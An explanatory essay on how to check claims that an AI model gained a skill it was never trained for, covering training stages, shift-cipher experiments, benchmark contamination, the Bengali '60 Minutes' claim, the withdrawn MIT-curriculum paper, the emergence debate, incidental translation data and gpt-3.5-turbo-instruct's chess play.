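# Checking claims that an AI model acquired a capability it was never trained for

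## How a model is trained, and where a skill can come from

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer sets up a training process that adjusts the numbers, rather than writing in skills by hand, and people then test the finished model to find out what it can do. Sometimes it can do something its developer had not planned, and people say it picked up a skill nobody trained it for, as in a much-discussed 2023 case involving Bengali.

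The claim that a model acquired a capability it was never trained for rests on three premises. The first is that the capability is real, meaning that the model succeeds reliably on a whole class of tasks, including instances the tester did not choose in advance, and doesn't just give a few good answers. The second is that training contained no relevant signal. A training signal is anything in training (text, labelled examples, rewards) that pushes a model towards the skill, whether or not anyone intended it. The third is that nothing at test time supplied the answer. Checking any of these premises requires knowing roughly what happens in training.

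### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. A token is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. For example, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, collected seven-letter words that GPT-4 handles as exactly two tokens. Our World in Data (2026) explains that the size of a language model's training data is usually measured in tokens.

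Pretraining can teach a model skills that no one specified, because the model learns to predict the next token in text that contains examples of nearly everything people do in writing. Knowing some geography helps to predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", and being able to solve an equation helps to predict the last line of its solution.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models of its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 25 trillion, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). No one has read all of NVIDIA's corpus, which would take a person about 160,000 years at five tokens a second without a break. Engineers pick the sources, and software sorts and filters the text. NVIDIA's corpus has 16 broad categories. The largest is text from web crawls, and the others include computer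 code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic writing and a good deal of text that other models wrote.

A computer can search training data that is too large for a person to read, but only for things with a recognizable form, which a skill often lacks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Embers of Autoregression* when they tried to count how often simple ciphers occur in C4, a public corpus of web text. They searched for common words in enciphered form, but got far too many false hits to check by hand. For example, one cipher turns "stop" into "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They settled for counting documents that mention a cipher by name or by a stock phrase.

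### Post-training

After pretraining, a model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a web page might. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model with example answers, preferences or rewards.

Training on example answers works much like pretraining, except that the model learns to predict good replies to requests. NVIDIA used more than 7 million such samples. Other companies' models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, generated many of the replies. A model can therefore acquire a skill by imitating another model, whose own training data may not be public.

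In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example reply to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. NVIDIA used 21 environments, each a supply of tasks with a way to score them, covering mathematics, code, puzzles, safety and more. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts. For qualities that no program can check, NVIDIA trained a separate model on human preferences and used its scores as the reward. DeepSeek instead trained a specialist model for each of several fields, first with example answers and then with rewards. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

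McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their 2023 analysis because pretraining was much longer. Leaving post-training out of an analysis of a 2026 model would miss a good part of what the developer deliberately taught the model.

### Seven routes to one skill

A rotation cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure can decode them all. Suppose a model can decode such messages, although its developer never set out to teach it to. The skill could have come from explanations on the web, solved examples, synthetic exercises, rewards, examples in the prompt, a tool, or practice on something else.

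The web is a likely source of a model's skill with shift ciphers. Pages about ciphers usually explain the method with a shift of 1, because it is the simplest, or of 3, because Julius Caesar used it. Puzzle forums contain messages in rot-13, which people use there to hide spoilers, and sometimes contain the solutions too. Text like this is called incidental data, because it teaches a skill although nobody collected it for that purpose. McCoy and colleagues counted the shifts used in C4, a dataset of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. They then had GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift, naming the shift and giving one example of it each time. GPT-4 got 82 percent right at shift 1, 76 percent at shift 3, at least half at shift 13, and under 3 percent at every other shift.

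Difficulty cannot explain this, since shift 2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 handled well. The match with the corpus is imperfect, because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3. C4 was also only a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished training data, and a document that mentions a cipher need not contain a solved message. Even so, GPT-4 did well on only three particular shifts under these conditions, which falls short of a capability for rotation ciphers.

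Developers also generate training exercises. NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a widely used coding test, had other models write problems and solutions based on them, and used about 15 million of the results in pretraining. It added 3.5 million multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *SynLogic* (2025), a collection of 35 kinds of logic exercise for training models, includes one called "Cipher". Many of its exercises are based on existing tests. One of these tests, *KOR-Bench* (2024), has a cipher section with deliberately altered rules, meant to show whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule. It became a source of training material about seven months after its release.

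Training by reward can give a model unlimited practice of the same kind. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues released more than 100 programs that generate exercises and check the answers. One of them, caesar_cipher, produces messages at any shift from 1 to 25, so a model that trained on it would have no reason to be weak at shift 2. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a study of training by reward, lists caesar_cipher among its selected tasks. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super with Reasoning Gym, but its report does not list the tasks it used, so someone who found that the model decodes shift 8 could not tell from the report whether it had practised that task.

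Reward training can make a model better at ciphers even if it doesn't include any. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1 to reason in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded shift 12, which is rare on the web, about as well as rot-13 when the hidden sentence was ordinary. With less probable sentences, it was still better at rot-13. OpenAI did not publish the training details, so the improvement on shift 12 could come from direct practice, better general reasoning, or both.

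A model can also pick up a skill after training has ended. In in-context learning, it picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to its numerical weights. When Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy put a worked, step-by-step decoding of a shift cipher in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero at most shifts to an average of 32 percent. Some of that gain is elicitation, which means bringing out a skill the model already had, because GPT-4 must have known the alphabet beforehand to carry out the steps.

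Other experiments separate learning from the prompt and recall of training data more cleanly. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), a network of the type used in language models was trained on prompts that each used a different scrambled alphabet. There are 26 factorial such alphabets, about 2 to the power 88, so the one in the test was almost certainly new to the network. It still worked out the substitutions from the pairs in the prompt, though training had taught it how to do so. The evidence for general-purpose models is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words in the prompt using either a consistent code or one that could not be reversed, and with two exceptions models did better with the consistent code. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether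 current models could infer grammatical features of a language from sentences paired with translations. Enciphering the language cut the rate at which Google's Gemma 4 could name it from 64 percent to zero. With recall mostly blocked, increasing the number of sentence pairs from 16 to 128 raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, so it learned a little from the prompt.

A model can also get correct answers by running code, without having the skill itself. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and then give the answer. Every function worked when the researchers ran it, but many of the answers GPT-4o wrote out itself were wrong. If a model like that were allowed to run its code, it would decode nearly everything, and a tester who saw only the final answers could easily conclude that it can decode the cipher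 without the program.

The remaining route is transfer, where practice on one task improves performance on another. Decoding a rotation cipher requires knowing the alphabet, counting, and carrying out many small steps in order, all of which a model can learn from other tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, only on algorithmic puzzles, and its score rose from 24 to 53 percent in algebra and from 1 to 23 percent in geometry. Part of such a gain may come from learning to format answers as the checker expects, especially where the score starts near zero. Gains also differed between models. After training on generated mathematics exercises, the same Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1. Still, transfer does happen, and it is usually what people mean when they say that nobody trained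 a model for a skill. Showing that a skill came from transfer requires ruling out the other six routes.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark, such as HumanEval or MMLU, is a set of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring them. The questions represent a larger class, just as twenty exam questions represent a year's course, and the score is useful as evidence of how a model would do on other questions in that class.

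Contamination is the presence of test items or their equivalents in the training data. It takes several forms, but in each of them a model may answer an item correctly because it has seen it in training. The correct answer is then little evidence that the model can handle other items of the same class. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

Musawi and Lu proposed the rotation cipher as a benchmark for this reason, since anyone can write a new message in seconds and the procedure is the same at every shift. With English words, GPT-4o in December 2024 got 82 percent right at shift 3, 40 percent at shift 6 and 34 percent at shift 9. With nonsense words, it got 16 percent right at shift 3. The researchers attributed both drops to contamination, because shift 3 is common on the web and the model may have memorized how everyday words look in cipher.

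When the task is decoding, the second drop could also come from language models' tendency to produce probable text. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51 to 13 percent when the hidden sentence was a jumble. This tendency would lower accuracy on nonsense words even if the model had memorized nothing. Encoding is a better test because the correct output looks like gibberish whether the input is a real word or a nonsense word. GPT-4o encoded English words at shift 3 correctly 64 percent of the time and nonsense words 4 percent, which is hard to explain unless the model had memorized some words.

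### Why the origin matters

An evaluator who knows where a skill came from can infer something about untested cases. Skills that come from data or rewards are often predictable. Before testing GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues looked at web text and, based on it, predicted that the model would do well at cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and badly at the rest. A developer who knows the source of an unwanted skill can also filter out the documents or drop the exercises that teach it, though a cipher explained on thousands of pages is harder to remove than one reward environment.

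If a skill came from general improvement, the developer can't remove it by taking cipher text out of the training data. Other models will probably gain the skill as they reach a similar level, including models whose developers never look for it. This hardly matters for a harmless puzzle, but if the skill helps with a dangerous task, a safety team has to worry about a whole generation of models rather than just one.

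When the answer came from the prompt or a tool, the skill comes partly from the set-up. The same model may fail without its Python interpreter, and a weaker model may succeed with one, so a test has to match how people will use the model.

If the model was recalling examples from its training data, it will fail on new cases, and its answers may give no sign that they are wrong. GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence written in a shift cipher with a shift of 8. The sentence meant "But this time, there may also be another reason", but GPT-4 returned a fluent, wrong English sentence about thinking and then being silent.

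## What "never trained for" and "unexpected" can mean

People infer generalization from the three premises that the capability is real, training contained no relevant signal, and the answer was not supplied at test time. Generalization here means that the model succeeded on items that differ in some stated respect from everything in its training.

If the premises are all true, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because they rule out luck, practice and help as explanations. If any of them is false, the model may still have generalized, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion. Most disputes concern the second premise, partly because people use "never trained for" to mean at least five different things.

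### Five readings of the second premise

Here they run from the weakest to the strongest, with the rotation cipher at shift 8 as the example.

| Reading | What it means for the cipher | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody aimed at the skill | No one at the company set out to teach ciphers | The developer's word |
| No labelled examples or rewards for it | Nobody gave the model solved shift-8 messages as exercises, or rewarded it for decoding them | Complete records of the exercises and rewards |
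| No instances in the corpus | No shift-8 message appears next to its solution anywhere in training | A search of the whole corpus |
| No task sharing its rule | No rotation cipher appears at any shift | A search for every variant, and a decision about what counts as the same rule |
| Nothing from which the rule could be inferred | No description of ciphers, and no alphabet or counting to work one out from | None that anyone could realistically gather |

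A developer can say what it intended the model to learn and, if it keeps good records, which training tasks and rewards it used, but it usually can't be sure what a web crawl contained because nobody has read all of it.

It can be hard to decide what counts as the same rule. A person who can decode shift 3 can also decode shift 8, but GPT-4 did well at shift 3 and almost always failed at shift 8, so for that model they were closer to two tasks. A tester who finds only shift-3 messages in the corpus therefore can't immediately tell whether the model had seen the relevant rule.

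On the strongest reading, "never trained for" means that training contained nothing from which the model could infer the rule. This conflicts with the conclusion it is supposed to support, because a model needs something to generalize from. If the prompt gave no basis for inferring the rule either, reliable success would have no explanation, and the sensible response would be to recheck the test. The most anyone can defensibly claim is that no task in training shared the rule, though the model had material from which to infer it.

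Listeners often mistake the weakest reading for the strongest, and everyday speech encourages this. Someone who says she was never taught French usually means that she had no lessons and didn't grow up around French, since lessons and exposure tend to go together for people. But a language model learns mostly from text that nobody chose to teach a particular skill, so it may have seen thousands of examples of something its developers say they never taught it.

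### The model that "was never trained to know" Bengali

CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* is the transcript of a *60 Minutes* broadcast from April 2023. In it, the correspondent Scott Pelley said that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. His example was a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that with very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then said that people in the field call such systems a "black box".

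In the transcript, neither executive says that the training data lacked Bengali. That claim came from Pelley, and others added to it as they repeated it. The *60 Minutes* Twitter account posted that the program spoke a foreign language "it was never trained to know". Al-Sibai wrote in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On* that Manyika had admitted as much. When the clip later resurfaced, NDTV attributed the description of the Bengali translation to Pichai.

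Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's paper on the model, PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that, according to the paper, Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the training data. The training data contained 780 billion tokens, so that share is about 200 million tokens, which would take a person some fifteen months to read without a break at five tokens a second. The Daily Beast reported a similar figure from the same paper, roughly 194 million tokens in the Bengali alphabet. Fox News gave the share as 0.006 percent, which would be only 47 million tokens and does not match the paper's count.

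Mitchell argued that prompting a model in Bengali elicits the Bengali it already has. She added that no AI could speak a well-formed language it had never had access to. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT, allowed that a model might also manage Bengali after training on an overlapping language, such as Assamese, Oriya or Hindi. So even a corpus with no Bengali might not satisfy the strongest reading.

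Google defended a much weaker claim than Pelley's. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English, but Google had not trained it to translate between languages or to answer questions. According to Post, it had learned to do those things "on its own". The 200 million tokens of Bengali in PaLM's training data contradict Pelley's sentence but not Post's statement. CBS did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News, though a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program in the clip was PaLM and not Google's chatbot Bard. Pelley's sentence remains in the transcript without a correction.

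A year earlier, Pichai had gone further than Post. Presenting PaLM at Google's 2022 developer conference, he said it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning that the corpus held no instances of the task. A search of the corpus can test that kind of claim. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran one in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* and counted 43,046 Bengali–English parallel texts. It may well be true that nobody at Google set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, but all three stronger readings are false.

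The broadcast was also vague about the skill. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM on 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. When a prompt without examples asked for a Bengali translation, PaLM replied in Bengali only about two-thirds of the time. With five example translations in the prompt, it did so essentially every time, and the translations were better. So PaLM could translate into Bengali, though not perfectly, and some of what it needed came from the prompt.

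### A perfect score on the MIT curriculum

A claim can also fail on the first and third premises. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (EECS stands for electrical engineering and computer science) circulated widely on Twitter because it reported that GPT-4 could earn a perfect score on undergraduate mathematics and computer science at MIT. The paper has since been withdrawn. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 exercises and exam questions from 30 courses and picked 288 at random for the test, leaving out questions with images or without solutions.

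GPT-4 first answered every question without any examples. GPT-4 also graded each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the official solution. If an answer scored below 5, the researchers added the three most similar questions from their collection, with solutions, to the prompt and had GPT-4 try again. For questions that still scored below 5, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, then had GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answer. They also had it answer in the role of various experts. They stopped working on a question once its answer got full marks, and described this as continuing "until achieving a perfect score".

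Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper on 16 June and began to suspect the dataset within two hours. According to Wccftech's summary, they found that ten of the 288 questions were unsolvable, so no honest method could have scored above about 97 percent. If GPT-4 had full marks, either the prompts gave it the solutions or the grading was wrong.

The students found that solutions had leaked into the prompts through the example questions. The dataset's design made this likely. Its 4,550 items were the separate parts of 1,679 questions, and the researchers put each question's shared introduction in front of every part. A search for the items most similar to part (b) of a problem would often have returned parts (a) and (c), with their solutions. The third premise is false here because the prompt supplied answers or something close to them.

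The grading and the retries weakened the first premise too. Suppose a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten. If a model gets four tries at a question it cannot solve, and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A flawless grader would not have removed the advantage of retries, because it has the official solution, and each rejection reveals that the last answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. With up to four independent guesses, stopping at the first right one, the chance rises to 68 percent. About one in six items in the full collection was multiple choice.

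Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset private so that it would not contaminate the training data of future models. This protects later tests against failures of the second premise, but not against solutions in the prompt.

When the students reran the test with no examples in the prompt and graded the first 96 answers, about 58 percent were correct and about 32 percent were wrong. The rest were mostly correct or invalid. These figures are provisional because people, including volunteers with doctoral-level expertise, were still checking the grades. They suggest that GPT-4 could solve a good share of MIT coursework on the first attempt, a substantial result for 2023, but they do not support the perfect score.

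### Surprise and absence of training

News reports often combine two separate claims, that a skill was unexpected and that nothing in training taught it. The first depends on what people predicted, and the second on the training data and rewards. PaLM's ability in Bengali surprised people, although its training corpus contained a lot of Bengali. A model can also generalize without surprising anyone. If it can add nearly any two three-digit numbers, nobody is surprised when it adds a pair that appears nowhere in its training data.

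The word "emergent" did much to blur the difference between "never trained for" and "unexpected". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper collected dozens of examples in which small models performed at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

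Some of these jumps surprised experts. One test, Word in Context, measures how well a model understands words in use. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance after seeing a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

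The definition doesn't mention what the training data contains. Wei and colleagues noted that many families of models use the same number of training examples at every size. If the small and large models learn from the same text, any examples of the skill were available to both, and the jump shows only that the large model made use of them. Wei and colleagues also wrote that these tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training". In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei described the abilities as ones that the model's trainer had not explicitly specified, since the training objective was only to predict the next word. That is the weakest of the five readings, and it is true of nearly everything a model learns in pretraining.

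### Whether the jumps were real

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models rather than from the models themselves.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. An equal rise in *p* from 0.50 to 0.65 moves the score only from 0.001 to 0.013, which would be barely visible on a graph. If per-token accuracy improves steadily with model size, the skill will therefore seem to be absent in smaller models and then appear suddenly in larger ones.

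A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score *z* grows slowly with model scale *s*, so that *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and a success is counted whenever *z* is above a threshold τ. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at log *s* = (τ − *b*)/*a*, although *z* grows smoothly through that point. Multiple-choice tests work somewhat like this, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one, and then it gets full credit.

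Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers rescored addition problems to give credit for partly correct answers, the sudden jump in scores became a gradual rise.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this in their 2022 paper, which warned that exact match could make steady improvement look like emergence. They also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, also showed jumps.

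Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. It scored two multiple-choice tests by accuracy, by the probability the model gave the right option, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so a pass mark cannot explain these jumps.

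Other researchers used small models, where they could control more of the conditions. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) uses a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a clear case of an ability that small models lack, but the task was built for the purpose and may be of little help in predicting when a commercial model will learn chemistry. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time.

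Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other arbitrary choices. Their results on a test of adding longer numbers fell into two groups, even on a continuous measure. A researcher who trains only one model at each size could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the ability appears at a threshold size, when the larger model may only have had a better chance of succeeding.

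By 2026 the debate had moved beyond whether the choice of metric explains all of the reported cases or none of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, it explains only some, and researchers still can't tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Someone checking a news report can ask for the results on a continuous measure and, if the developer has them, results from more than one training run at each model size.

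None of this settles whether a model was trained for a skill. A gradual improvement can come from generalization, and a sudden one can come from text that was in the training data all along. Another criticism bears more directly on that question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". If Lu and colleagues are right, the model learned part of each skill from the examples in its prompt and the rest from its training data, so a claim that it had neither source fails on the second and third premises.

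## How unnoticed data teaches a skill

A model can get practice at a task nobody meant to teach it, because ordinary text often contains examples of that task being done. A news story quotes a politician in French and adds "which translates as" before the English. A programmer describes a function in one line and then writes it. Someone on the discussion site Reddit ends a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a one-sentence summary. Predicting the next token in these places means predicting part of a translation, a working program or a summary, so pretraining gives the model practice at producing each.

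*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, puts this in terms of probabilities. An ordinary translation system learns *p*(output | input), the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A system that does many tasks needs *p*(output | input, task). When the text before a token includes an English sentence and the words "in French, this is", a language model is in effect learning *p*(output | input, task), and the person who wrote the page has supplied the label.

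Passages like these are a tiny share of the web, but they still add up to a lot of text in a very large corpus. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, one part in 100,000 is 300 million tokens.

### French in a corpus of English

OpenAI met this problem with GPT-2. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed rudimentary translation among the things the model could do "without task-specific training". OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. It had removed pages that were not in English.

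Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's translation by giving it a prompt with pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5. The researchers attributed the better result in English to GPT-2's strong command of the language.

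Even this modest skill surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over WebText. It found 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000 of the corpus and 500 times less than researchers normally used to train such translation systems. Still, 10 megabytes is well over a million words. The paper also prints WebText passages with French and English side by side, including the politician's "which translates as". GPT-2's training data therefore contained examples of translation, although the researchers did not test how much its skill depended on them.

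Like GPT-2's corpus, other supposedly English corpora contain text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six such corpora, line by line. Other languages made up less than 1 percent of each, but that amounted to between 300,000 and 406 million tokens per corpus. One of the six was C4, whose makers had already used a classifier to remove other languages.

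Classifiers make mistakes, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English in each corpus. In a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were English, often short bits of dialogue in dialect. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus, only 12 were English, and two contained a text together with its translation.

They then tested models trained on these corpora in about fifty other languages. One task was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In German and Portuguese, among others, the "English" model T5 did better than a version of BERT that Google had deliberately trained on many languages. For another model, RoBERTa, accuracy in a language rose with the amount of that language in its training data (rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67, depending on model size). A language's similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. The link with the amount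 of data was much weaker for T5 and BERT, perhaps because both replace many unfamiliar characters with a blank placeholder.

Earlier papers had presented such results as transfer to languages the models had never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that this was wrong, but a correlation cannot show how much of the skill comes from the stray non-English text. Measuring that would require a model trained on text known to be only English, and they doubted that anyone could produce such a corpus at scale.

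### Taking the translations out

Briakou and colleagues, whose count of Bengali translations is relevant to the *60 Minutes* claim, tried the closest alternative with PaLM's data. They first had to find the translations among its 780 billion tokens.

Software labelled the language of every token and flagged the 1.4 percent of passages that had both a run of English and a run of another language. The researchers read 100 of the English–French ones. Twenty contained translations, 20 had related content in the two languages, such as a summary, 55 mixed the languages without such a connection, as when a page in one language cited a book title in the other, and five were errors. A second program then turned each sentence in the flagged passages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences across languages when their numbers were close enough.

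The method found more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages, though only 0.34 percent of passages contained one. The true number of pairs is probably higher, because the method ignored languages outside those 44, translations that did not involve English, and anything shorter than a sentence.

The pairs were also good enough to train an ordinary translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained one from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. Many of the sentences in PaLM's data even followed a label such as "French:", the format researchers usually use to prompt a language model to translate.

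To measure what the translations contributed, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of its data. They then trained them again after replacing every example with a detected translation, 0.5 percent of the total, with other text. Most of the replacement text was bilingual too, so the models still saw plenty of foreign words. These are the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

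| Model size | Examples in the prompt | With translations | Without translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

With no examples in the prompt, the small model lost more than half its score, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. When the researchers removed all the non-English text they could detect, the larger model still scored 17.3 without examples, but it could only handle languages written in the Latin alphabet.

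Two explanations fit this. The larger model may need fewer examples, so the foreign text the detector missed was enough. It may also learn more from indirect evidence, such as the many words that French and English share. Only the second would be generalization in a fairly strong sense, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. No one removed the translations from the training data of the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so it is also unknown how much worse that model would have been without them.

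### The language model that played chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model meant to follow written instructions, and people soon noticed that it played chess well. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) told readers they "should be very surprised by this". Earlier programs that played well had been built for games, with the rules written in, but this one only predicted text. Carlini gave it the moves so far in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard way to record a game ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), and it continued with the next move. It beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves.

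*Debunking the Chessboard* put the model's Elo chess rating at about 1750, roughly the level of a solid club player. It also found illegal moves in 16 percent of games, though Carlini saw none in several thousand moves.

Carlini played a few dozen games in positions that had never occurred online, and the model still did well, so it was not reciting games. But it played like something that predicts what people write. When he opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model answered with the same terrible move, as people often do when joking. He also gave it chess puzzles in two forms, with the same position reached either through moves from a real game or through legal but absurd ones. The model solved only half as many with the absurd history. Carlini thought it might be imitating weaker players, or might have lost track of the board.

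He could only guess where the skill came from. He suggested that most games people post online are good, so the most likely next move is usually a decent one.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against the chess program Stockfish at its easiest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The forum post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists Dynomight's four possible explanations. Large models might all learn chess in pretraining and lose the skill when developers train them to chat. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have seen more chess than the others. Its architecture might suit the game. Or other kinds of training data might interfere with learning chess. Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening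 with LLMs and chess* discussed whether a language model might hand the game to a specialized program.

Carlini's results make a hidden chess program unlikely. Such a program needs little more than the current position to choose a move, so an absurd move history should not have halved the score. It also should not have joined in the Bongcloud, and illegal moves are hard to explain if a chess program was choosing them.

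By then, OpenAI had published a better clue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), a paper about using weak models to train stronger ones. It used chess puzzles as one of its tests, and an appendix notes that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI must therefore have deliberately selected the games by player strength, although outsiders had been treating chess skill as a by-product of reading English.

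The disclosure covers GPT-4, however, and the appendix does not mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The link between the two is an inference from indirect evidence. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that davinci-002, another OpenAI model, wrote a chess game in 4 percent of its responses to an empty prompt. A smaller model, babbage-002, did so in 1 percent. Chess games are short documents, so their share of the training tokens was probably lower than these percentages, and OpenAI may have added them after pretraining. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI regularly trained its models of that period on chess games.

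*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that a language model with just 50 million parameters also learned to play chess, from game records alone. After a day of training it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. A few days later it had reached 1500.

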